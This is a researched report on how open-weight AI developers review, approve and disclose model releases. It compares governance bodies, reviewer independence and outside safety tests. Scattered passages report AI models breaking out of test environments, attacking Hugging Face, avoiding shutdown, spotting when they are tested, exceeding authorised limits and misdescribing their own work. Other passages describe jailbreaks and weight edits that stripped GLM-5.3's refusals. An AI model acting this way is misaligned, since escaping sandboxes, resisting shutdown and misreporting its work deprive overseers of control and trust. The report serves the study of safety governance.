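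This may have been reasonable for models well behind the leading ones, which is how the company describes them. But all three kinds of test it lists examined the model, not whether defenders were ready. Defender readiness has yet to decide a release on its own, and its real test will come when Thinking Machines has a model stronger than any open one. The company also doesn't say who would judge whether defenders are ready. Neither the model cards nor the post names an approver or internal review body.

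### WizardLM-2 and the missed test

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within hours. The team had made it by fine-tuning Mixtral-8x22B, which Mistral had released the week before.

The team explained the withdrawal in a post on X dated 16 April, which Android Authority reproduces. It said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step that checks whether a model produces abusive or otherwise offensive text. The team wrote that it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new release process, and that it was completing the test quickly.

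The role of Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board is less well documented. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a report in The Information that cites an employee familiar with the process. According to that employee, the board had to approve every AI model before publication and tested whether models could carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

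In October 2023, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with OpenAI for the most advanced models. WizardLM-2 was neither an OpenAI model nor among the most advanced, so by April 2024 either the joint board covered a wider range of models or Microsoft had given the same name to a board of its own.

If the employee was right, this was a strong rule on paper, because a body outside the research team could refuse any release. But the researchers were able to upload the weights without completing a required test. It isn't known whether they bypassed the board or the board approved the model without noticing the missing test. Either way, the procedure depended on people remembering it. Weights have to be checked before anyone can upload them, which a company could ensure, for instance, by letting only the reviewers publish from its account.

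Microsoft removed the official copies of WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face, but several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it there, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media. OctoAI, a hosting company, continued to offer the model to its customers. OctoAI wrote in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* that the withdrawal had increased interest, as Reddit users sought out a model they presumed to be toxic.

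OctoAI then had a testing company, Vijil, do roughly the toxicity testing that Microsoft's researchers had left out. WizardLM-2 passed 98.33% of the tests, compared with 89.46% for Mixtral, the model it was based on. WizardLM-2 did slightly worse than Mixtral on one small set of deliberate attacks, failing two of 50. OctoAI had an interest in a good result because it was selling access to the model, and Vijil's test may not match Microsoft's. Still, the figures suggest that WizardLM-2 would probably have passed Microsoft's test, and that by this measure it was safer than Mixtral, which anybody could already download.

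The mistake seems to have done little harm, but only because the model was fairly harmless. Withdrawing the model would have worked no better if the researchers had missed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons. The withdrawal had a modest effect. Microsoft stopped distributing the model itself, and cautious businesses had a reason to avoid the copies. It is unclear whether the team ever finished its test or officially released the model again.

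### Microsoft's Phi models and its current rules

Microsoft has a better record with Phi, its main open-weight family, which consists of small models. For Phi-3, the developers ran quality and safety tests on each saved version of the model and used the results to choose which versions to send to Microsoft's central AI Red Team. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), they then built new training data to correct the problems the red team reported, and eventually chose the best candidate for release. The paper calls this a "break-fix" cycle.

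The red team is separate from the people who build Phi, which gives it some independence, and its findings changed the models. But a developer can repeat the cycle of testing and improving a model many times without anyone asking whether to publish it. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that pre-deployment review and red teaming covered every Phi release. That process, if staff followed it, would prevent a lapse like the one with WizardLM-2.

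Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) now sets stricter rules for the company's most advanced models. Staff first run general tests of reasoning, planning and software engineering to look for early signs of dangerous abilities. If a model performs at the frontier, evaluators assess it more deeply and try to draw out its full abilities, including by fine-tuning it. They are supposed to account for the resources a real attacker would have. They then rate the model low, medium, high or critical in each risk area, and may consider how much it adds to existing tools, including open-weight models.

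At Microsoft, staff send the results to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, with a recommendation. In it, they must argue that safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium, that the marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the model can be deployed securely. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft identifies these approvers by role but not by name, and subjects the framework to internal audit and oversight by the board of directors. Internal experts independent of the development team decide whether to involve outsiders. The framework does not mention the Deployment Safety Board.

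Microsoft doesn't set out a separate procedure for publishing weights, but its rules would make it very hard to publish the weights of a dangerous model. If a model is rated high-risk before safeguards, its weights must be encrypted and access to them restricted, which rules out publishing them. Meta's April 2026 rules, by contrast, describe how it would assess a model for open release.

The framework probably matters little for the models that Microsoft releases openly. It covers models that fall under the frontier provisions of laws such as the EU's AI Act, plus models that Microsoft has fine-tuned using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning normally takes far less than that, so the framework would almost certainly not cover a new model like WizardLM-2, or many small models. Microsoft's general AI programme governs the models that the framework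 doesn't cover.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features under that programme in the year to June 2026, or about ten every working day. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they want to launch, and the system automatically directs them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft has added quality checks on the results. The method is practical at that volume, but it depends on accurate answers, and a team that misunderstands the process, as the WizardLM researchers did, may also misunderstand the questions.

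Over the same year, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms on general AI risk and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological and cyber weapons. In its account of this work, Microsoft does not link any of them to a particular open-weight release. One of its recent open models is Fara-7B, a very small model that operates a computer for the user.

### Google and Nvidia

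Google keeps its strongest models, the Gemini family, on its own servers and publishes the weights of a smaller family called Gemma. In its model card for Gemma 3, released in March 2025, Google described tests that staff ran separately from the development team to inform the release decision. These testers withheld the prompts from the developers, who therefore could not train the model to pass, and reported notable results to Google's Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the release review.

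Google also said at the time that it matched the intensity of testing to a model's abilities, and that thorough tests of stronger models often informed its view of weaker ones. This saves work and makes sense for judging abilities, since a model that is weaker than Gemini in every field should be less dangerous in capable hands. But it has the same weakness as OpenAI's use of o3 as a reference for gpt-oss, because an ability that is acceptable in a hosted Gemini may be too dangerous in a downloadable Gemma. Gemma 3 is also an old model by now, so its card may not reflect how Google reviews its current models.

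Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, sells the processors on which most open models run. Meta and Mistral use licences to protect their own sales, but Nvidia earns money when other companies run a model on its chips, whoever developed it. For example, Thinking Machines trained Inkling on Nvidia equipment, and every hardware configuration it lists for Inkling-Small uses Nvidia processors. The commercial motive that led Meta to close its best models is therefore much weaker at Nvidia, and a reviewer there who wanted to withhold a model would be arguing against the company's main business.

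A joint paper by Nvidia and Microsoft sorts the risks of using open models into five categories and 30 narrower types, Help Net Security reported. The companies advise businesses to confirm where a model came from before testing how it behaves, ideally by checking a cryptographic signature, because testing can't prove that a file is the one its developer published. They also recommend watching for altered versions and newly discovered weaknesses after deployment.

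This guidance is useful to a bank or a hospital, and it would have helped anyone who came across a reposted copy of WizardLM-2. But it covers what customers should do once the weights are public, not who at Nvidia reviews a Nemotron model beforehand or who can refuse to release it.

### The four developers compared

In the table, "not disclosed" means that the developer published an account of its decision and left the point out. "Not established" means only that the question remains open, and the company may have answered it elsewhere.

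| Developer | Named review body | Named approver | Outside reviewers | Tests after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines (Inkling) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI, Apollo Research | Yes, on versions with refusals suppressed |
| Microsoft (WizardLM-2, 2024) | Deployment Safety Board, according to an unnamed employee | The same board, according to the same employee | Not established | Not established |
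| Microsoft (Phi) | AI Red Team, which tests the models | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Microsoft (most advanced models, 2026 rules) | No single body; staff make a recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Qualified third parties, as the risk requires | Fine-tuning is part of the deeper assessment |
| Google (Gemma 3, 2025) | Responsibility and Safety Council | Not established | Not established | Not established |
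| Nvidia (Nemotron) | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

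## How independent are the reviewers from the people who want to release?

No major developer of open-weight models has shown publicly that its reviewers could stop a release against the wishes of the person in charge. DeepSeek's ethics committee formally comes closest, because it must approve the company's most capable open releases, but press accounts don't cover who picks its members. OpenAI has published much more about its Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. Companies in other industries have divided this kind of responsibility for longer, and researchers have proposed that AI developers copy them.

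### Three lines of defence

Many companies split responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who build and sell a product, and they are responsible for the risks they create. The second is specialists in risk, security or compliance, who set rules and check the first line's work but answer to the same management. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors.

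*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies the three lines of defense model to AI companies, where it is often unclear whether researchers, engineers or someone else should manage risk. Assigning the model's roles could expose risks that nobody covers and help the board oversee management.

If a company requires a biology test before it publishes any weights, the research team runs the test, and risk staff judge whether it was good enough and what the result means. An internal auditor only checks whether the company followed its rule. The auditor might pick the last ten releases, check that each has a test result dated before the upload, and tell the directors about any that don't. Such a check might have shown Microsoft how easily its researchers could publish a model without the required toxicity test before they did so with WizardLM-2.

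Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for internal audit because dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, advanced models can spread quickly, and it is hard to stop a deployed model from causing harm. These reasons are stronger for open weights. Schuett concedes that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem could be serious in AI, since few professional auditors can tell whether a team tried hard enough to make its own model dangerous.

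*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers practical choices such as who should do the auditing and how often. Outsiders are more independent than employees, but using them exposes a company's secrets to more people. Frequent audits stay relevant but interrupt staff more often.

Few developers of open-weight models mention internal audit in their published rules. Microsoft does, for its most advanced models. OpenAI describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether its risk staff follow its Frontier Governance Framework. That sounds more like second-line work than internal audit, because OpenAI doesn't say those reviewers report to the board.

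### Six questions for outsiders

An outsider can judge how independent a reviewer is from safety frameworks, model cards and reviewers' own statements, by asking these questions.

1. Who appoints the reviewers, and who can dismiss them? A reviewer who could lose the post over an unwelcome finding has a reason to soften it. Fixed terms help only if the people who want releases don't control reappointment.
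2. To whom do they report? If a finding goes only to the executive who is sponsoring the release, it may go no further.
3. Can they block a release, or only advise? This matters more for weights than for a hosted model, because nobody can act on good advice once people have downloaded the files.
4. Do they also run product or revenue teams? Somebody who has promised customers a model by October would be judging their own deadline.
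5. Do they choose their own questions and see the raw evidence? Whoever selects the tests can avoid a bad result without falsifying anything, and a summary can leave out failed runs.
6. May they publish dissent? If not, outsiders can't tell a unanimous approval from an overruled objection. An executive who expects an objection to become public also has more reason to answer it.

The answers have to be read together, because a veto has little effect if the chief executive can immediately replace the person who holds it. An adviser without a veto may still have real influence if they can publish a dissent. For open weights, what matters most is who can block a release, followed by who can dismiss those people.

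The table answers these questions for the official or group closest to an internal reviewer at each company. OpenAI's answers come from its April 2025 framework and Meta's from its April 2026 rules. "Not reported" means press accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention the point, though DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary may cover it.

| | OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Meta: director of alignment and risk | DeepSeek: ethics committee | Mistral: no review body known |
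|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses them | The chief executive or his designate, for one-year terms | Not disclosed | Not reported | Not known |
| Whom they report to | The chief executive, with oversight by a board committee | The chief AI officer, who leads model development | Not reported | Not known |
| Power to block | None; they advise | Can require more tests or safeguards, but the chief AI officer can approve a model | Yes at L2 and L3; no approval needed at L1 | Not known |
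| Product or revenue roles | Members not named | Not disclosed | Some members come from the model, product and operations teams | Not known |
| Own questions and raw evidence | Can order more tests, but work mainly from staff reports | Helps set risk levels and can ask for more tests | Not reported | Not known |
| Right to publish dissent | None disclosed | None disclosed | Not reported | Not known |
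| Judgement | Well-informed adviser that depends on the chief executive | Least separate from the people who build the models | Strongest power to refuse, but independence unproven | No basis for a judgement |

OpenAI's group has the most freedom to choose its own questions. Under OpenAI's framework, it approves the threat models, which describe how someone could use a model to cause severe harm. It also decides whether unclear cases fall under the rules, and it can ask an outside expert for an opinion on the evidence staff give it.

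It is harder to tell whether members of OpenAI's review group have commercial jobs. OpenAI calls them company leaders in the framework but "internal safety leaders" in its announcement of the framework, and the second description would put them further from sales. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that they were all OpenAI staff. It also reported that a spokesperson had identified the group's leader, but that the framework did not list the members.

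OpenAI's column may also be out of date, because the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public, but says only that the review's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 rules, the group had to assess every covered release. The wording may be looser only because the post also covers research and internal use.

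At DeepSeek the three lines overlap. 程 (2026) reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the ethics committee both implements the policy and supervises it. Its members are therefore partly checking their own work.

### What reviewers depend on

Employees depend on management for pay and promotion, and often hold shares that gain value when a launch goes well. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Researchers and other employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The sources are unnamed, and they described a fear about closed models, not a decision that had already gone against them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow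 its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

Where safety staff sit in the company also affects their independence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team. OpenAI disputes this, but the newspaper did not withdraw the report. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company says its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now handle these subjects. If they do report to Jain, they are better protected from launch pressure than they would be under a product manager, whatever the team is called. Constantin worries instead that no single team now sees all the risks together.

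Outside reviewers depend on developers for contracts and access. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review. Concordia AI got better terms from DeepSeek for its assessment of V4 Pro. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that DeepSeek commissioned the work but agreed not to review, edit or veto the findings before publication. Concordia AI still has relationships to protect, since it has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei and worked with Z.AI on a risk framework for open-weight models. Its report also came out on 25 November, too late to affect the release of the version it assessed, which DeepSeek had released in August.

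Fangcun AI has evaluated models both with and without the developer's cooperation. It tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 with no money or special access from the company, which left it free to be blunt but limited it to what any customer could use. For Tencent's Hy4, Fangcun and Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, assessed the risks before Tencent published the weights. Their findings could still affect the release at that stage, but they could do the work only because Tencent gave them access. It is not known whether the findings influenced Tencent's decision to reduce the model's hacking abilities.

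Boards are supposed to check the chief executive, but they can't do so independently when the chief executive controls the votes. Zuckerberg controls them at Meta, and Liang Wenfeng still controls DeepSeek. Any internal audit team at either company would report to directors whom the founder could replace.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Zico Kolter chairs it, and OpenAI named as the other members Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. None of them works for OpenAI's management, but they rely on it for information, since the company's leaders brief them on the safety tests for major releases. The board also has less power over the chief executive in practice than it has formally. When it dismissed Sam Altman from that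 post in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

### When staff objected

Three cases are public in enough detail to show both what staff advised and what management did. Staff clearly failed to persuade management in one, partly succeeded in another, and got the release held back in the third. Only one case concerns open weights.

The clearest failure happened at OpenAI. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, New York Times reporting carried by DT Next, says two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to proceed as fast as possible to keep the releases on schedule. The Times saw these messages. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, its models broke out of their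 test environments and attacked Hugging Face, though better monitoring might not have prevented this. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and recognised a need to move faster on security. The warning concerned how closed models were tested, not whether to release them, but executives gave the release schedule as their reason for continuing.

The open-weight case is Meta's in 2023. Legal and policy staff opposed openly releasing the first LLaMA, and Meta restricted access to it. Meta then openly released Llama 2 over some executives' objections. The lawyers were mainly worried about blame and regulators, so this was not a case of safety specialists reporting a dangerous test result.

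OpenAI's management did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a closed model, in September 2026. Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* attributed the decision to security concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and for how it told users about its work. Jain explained the trade-off that a model that stays strictly within its limits may also give up too easily. Neither outlet reported whether the Safety Advisory Group had recommended the delay or whether anyone had argued for release. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when it had good reason to look careful.

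Altman cited safety tests when he postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, and Zuckerberg cited them for the delay to Muse, but no reviewer is known to have asked for either delay. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in 2024 accusing the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" for "shiny products". He was criticizing the company's general priorities, not a particular launch.

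Three cases are too few to show how often managers listen, and there are probably others. The record is also selective, because companies tend to announce that they have held back a model when people are already expecting it, and employees are more likely to approach reporters after a manager has ignored them. Outsiders don't hear about it when a reviewer asks for another test, gets it, and the model comes out a week late, or when a company abandons a model before mentioning it in public. Reporters also cover OpenAI far more closely than Mistral or DeepSeek, so the lack of similar stories about those two is weak evidence of how they treat their staff. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled an open-weight release because a safety reviewer objected.

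### The case for reviewing from inside

Companies have good reasons to do most of the review work themselves. Their staff know what went into a model, can retrain it with the company's own methods, and are more likely to notice when a result looks wrong. OpenAI's researchers, for example, worked with gpt-oss far longer than its outside reviewers could.

Insiders are also faster, and they can see systems that no outsider can access. Microsoft's central red team could examine versions of Phi-3 while its developers were still improving them. Some dangers appear well before a launch. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a reviewer hired to check the finished product would have arrived too late. Each outsider with early access is one more person who could leak secrets or weights.

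The company may also face lawsuits, regulators and angry customers for its mistakes, while an outside consultant who misses a danger mostly risks losing future work. Meta's lawyers raised the risks to the company with Zuckerberg in 2023, which suggests that fear of liability at least reaches the chief executive.

These are strong arguments for letting insiders run the tests, but much weaker ones for letting the people who want a release decide whether the results are good enough. The company gains revenue, reputation and developers who build on its model, while much of the harm from misuse would fall on people with no connection to the company. Liability only partly corrects this imbalance, because investigators may never learn which downloaded model an attacker used.

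This can distort decisions even when everyone is honest. The evidence is often ambiguous, as it was when o3, which OpenAI used as a reference for gpt-oss, fell just short of the expert mark on a biology test. A manager who wants to publish will be inclined to read such a result as a pass. One doubtful call may do no harm, but if people who want to publish make every call, most of the doubtful ones will probably favor release.

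OpenAI gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, but this is weak evidence against this objection because safety and commercial interest both favored that decision. The model overstepped its instructions and described its own work badly, so customers would have complained. The two interests conflict when a model works exactly as customers want but would also help an attacker, which is the usual problem with publishing a capable model's weights. No public case shows how a reviewer who objected to such a release was treated.

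A company could use in-house testers and still separate them from the release decision. It could give one senior reviewer the power to delay publication, let only the board dismiss that person, and allow a short public statement if the board overrules the delay. This would add little burden when the evidence is clear. It would work better at OpenAI than at Meta or DeepSeek, where the founder could change the board. Internal auditors could check periodically that nobody had bypassed the reviewer, but if they found a bypass after the weights were released, they could only prevent the next one.

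## What do developers publish after a release, and do outside tests agree?

Outside testers have mostly confirmed developers' claims about what their open-weight models can do, but have found the safeguards much weaker than the launch announcements suggested. Nearly all of these tests were published after the weights were released. For most Chinese releases, the developer had published no safety results to check.

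### Four things a developer can disclose

A developer can disclose its test results, how it ran the tests, why it approved the release, and who the reviewers were and what they thought. The table lists these from most to least commonly disclosed.

| Disclosure | Example | What readers still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Mistral's refusal rates for Large 4 | Whether the tests were hard enough |
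| Method | Meta's description of its uplift studies for Llama 3 | What result would have stopped the release |
| Reasoning | OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss | How anyone weighed the risks against the benefits |
| Reviewers' identity and views | METR's own statement on gpt-oss | What the company's internal reviewers advised |

Companies are most willing to publish test results because good scores also promote their models. No major developer of open-weight models is publicly known to have named the members of its internal review body and published their advice on a release.

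Results are common only for the best-known models. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a count by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found model-specific safety results for 31 of them. Nine of those results were available at or before launch, and the other 22 apparently came later. None of the companies had released a leading text model with published tests covering all three of hacking, biology and loss of control.

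SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). General statements didn't count. For example, DeepSeek says publicly that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests, but doesn't tie this to results for any version. SemiAnalysis also didn't extend a flagship's results to its smaller versions, so a company that tested its flagship thoroughly and then published five smaller versions would get credit for only one release in six.

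SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name and divide their versions differently. It also said that finding no result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. It gave no comparable figure for American developers. Many of the older models were too weak for tests of dangerous abilities to matter much. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how careful Chinese companies are, but it shows how little an outsider can verify.

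### Before or after the weights

OpenAI published its tests of gpt-oss on the same day as the weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open and promised to publish the full evaluation report later. DeepSeek added safety results for R1 eight months after releasing the model. The publication Transformer found no mention of safety tests in the system card for DeepSeek's V3.2.

Tests that staff finished before a release may well have informed the decision, even if the company reported them later. But the late report itself can't inform the decision, because outsiders see it only after the company has lost the chance to hold the weights back. The outside reviewers of gpt-oss got OpenAI to update one test and add another before release. If a reader had found the same gaps in a report published a month later, OpenAI could have corrected the report but not recalled the model. Staff who finish a report after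 the launch also have a reason to describe a borderline result as a pass, because the company has already released the model. Late reports still help businesses choose filters and can influence the next release.

Independent assessments usually come later still, as Concordia AI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro did. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after the Chinese developer Z.ai released the model.

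In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) counted only three assessments of Chinese models published by the US Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, by June 2026. All three appeared weeks or months after the models were released, and after the department had finished its technical analysis. Remler wants the department to publish within 72 hours of a release. That would warn defenders earlier, but people would already have downloaded the weights. To inform the decision to release, an assessor would need the model beforehand, which requires the developer's cooperation.

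### What the independent indexes measure

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies using public information and the companies' survey answers. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance and accountability, information sharing, and existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that could threaten all of humanity.

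No company got an A in any category. 민 (2026) reported in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* that Anthropic got an overall C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, in fourth place, a D+. Mistral, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI got an F, and Mistral came last in its first appearance. NDTV's article is inconsistent about DeepSeek, placing it fifth but also behind xAI, which came seventh. DeepSeek's F suggests that it came eighth and Z.AI fifth.

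On that reading, Z.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, all known for open models, finished fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth. The grades partly measure how much a company tells the graders, so these ranks aren't simply a judgement on open release. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, while Z.AI, which ranked highest of the four, isn't among the companies that the institute said had ignored it.

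Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework doesn't suit its way of developing models. The objection has some merit, since a company that leaves most safeguards to its customers will score badly when graded on the safeguards it runs itself. But it is a weaker excuse for publishing no capability thresholds, because a developer needs them at least as much when it can't recall its models.

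The grades also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, uses evidence collected up to 8 November, so it missed several major models released soon afterwards. The July 2026 grades predate Muse Spark Open, Z.AI's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights and the publication of DeepSeek's policy.

A single letter grade also doesn't show when a company loosens some rules and tightens others. The institute criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning their promises to stop development at certain levels of risk. Meta's April 2026 rules loosened one limit on release but tightened the tests for open models.

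Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored Mistral Medium 3, measures only what companies disclose. A company gets a point for each item it discloses adequately, and the scoring is strict about detail. Stanford CRFM accepted that DeepSeek's documents gave some information about how the company acquired V3's training data, but objected that they didn't distinguish pages DeepSeek had crawled itself from data in existing datasets, for example with e-books.

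The index's main weakness as a guide to safety is that it rewards companies for disclosure, whatever they disclose. Mistral, for example, could have earned a point by admitting that it had no thresholds. A company that tested carefully but published nothing would earn no points.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Z.AI had trained the model for this work. It reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.

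Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners, Z.AI published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

CAISI published an assessment on 17 September that judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. Both supported Z.AI's claim about the model's abilities. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos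 Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a second test, which had 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on four and Mythos Preview on six. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. A difference of four tasks is weak evidence on its own that GLM-5.3 is better than other open models.

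Anthropic's results on safeguards were much worse for Z.AI. The published version of GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. But simple techniques for getting round the refusals worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards running. When Anthropic's researchers altered the weights to suppress refusals, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and could still do most ordinary work. These results support Z.AI's claim that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but only for users who didn't try to get round the training. Anyone running the public weights themselves could also leave out the screening and monitoring systems.

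Anthropic had an interest in this result. It sells closed models, was considering a stock market listing, and was calling for slower AI development. Tom's Hardware pointed this out and added that altered open models are already common on Hugging Face and that running one as large as GLM-5.3 takes enormous computing power. The comparison with Claude was uneven because Anthropic compared a hosted service with all its protections to a file that anybody can edit, though attackers do face that choice. But CAISI, which has no product to sell, also found the model very capable. It isn't neutral either, because it belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a strategic rival.

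Z.AI had already responded to this kind of criticism at launch, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools that a few companies with closed models would otherwise control. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit. The two companies also agree that the model is dangerous, as Z.AI itself announced. They disagree about whether two weeks of preparation and some trained refusals were enough to justify publication. Neither assessment measured how many flaws defenders had repaired before the weights came out.

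The September findings couldn't change GLM-5.3 because Z.AI had already published it. Ding and Anderson don't mention the outside tests as a cause of Tencent's and Moonshot's later restraint.

Government testers have also measured how long defenders have before open models match the abilities of closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, gives a similar gap. Z.AI's two-week delay added little to the time defenders had, though it let the company's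 partners prepare for this particular model.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek gave outsiders less to check. Its most specific safety claim, from 2025, is about R1's separate risk control system. Concordia AI ran the August 2026 version of V4 Pro with and without such protections to test whether they made a difference.

When testers used attacks that adapted to the answers of DeepSeek's model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Adding guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, most of all in biology. The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with the guardrails, but broke safety rules much more often without them. So DeepSeek was probably right that its hosted service is safer than its models alone.

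Testers have also found that Chinese models sometimes resist human control. V4 Pro avoided shutdown in 40% of relevant tests without guardrails and 12% with them, and Kimi K3 got out of a test environment run by the UK institute.

The Straits Times reported that Fangcun AI had found DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including blackmail scenarios. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the company wanted to draw attention to problems common to large models, not to single out DeepSeek, according to *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* in the Global Times, a state newspaper.

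The same report argues that open weights give independent researchers more opportunity to examine a model than closed systems do. That is true in principle, and is one of the better arguments for publishing weights. But Fangcun and Concordia AI both tested DeepSeek's models through an API. Because they didn't retrain the weights, they probably underestimated what an attacker could make the models do. Like Fangcun, Concordia AI was also concerned that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested.

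DeepSeek may have acted on some of this. About a week after Concordia AI's report, it published its policy on systemic risk, which requires tests without server filters, much like the ones Concordia AI had run. DeepSeek could have known the results before publication, though no account of the policy says they influenced it.

### Misuse in the real world

On 29 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that a hacking group linked to China had used a DeepSeek model in a large campaign. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) says the group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The group used ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to hacking tools. CrowdStrike told a reporter that the attackers had broken into about 140 of the organisations, but its report confirmed what they did once inside at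 only nine.

CrowdStrike's researchers wrote that such tools would let small teams "quickly scale intrusions across many targets simultaneously" (quoted in The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*). CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, and its recommendations include using a product like its own.

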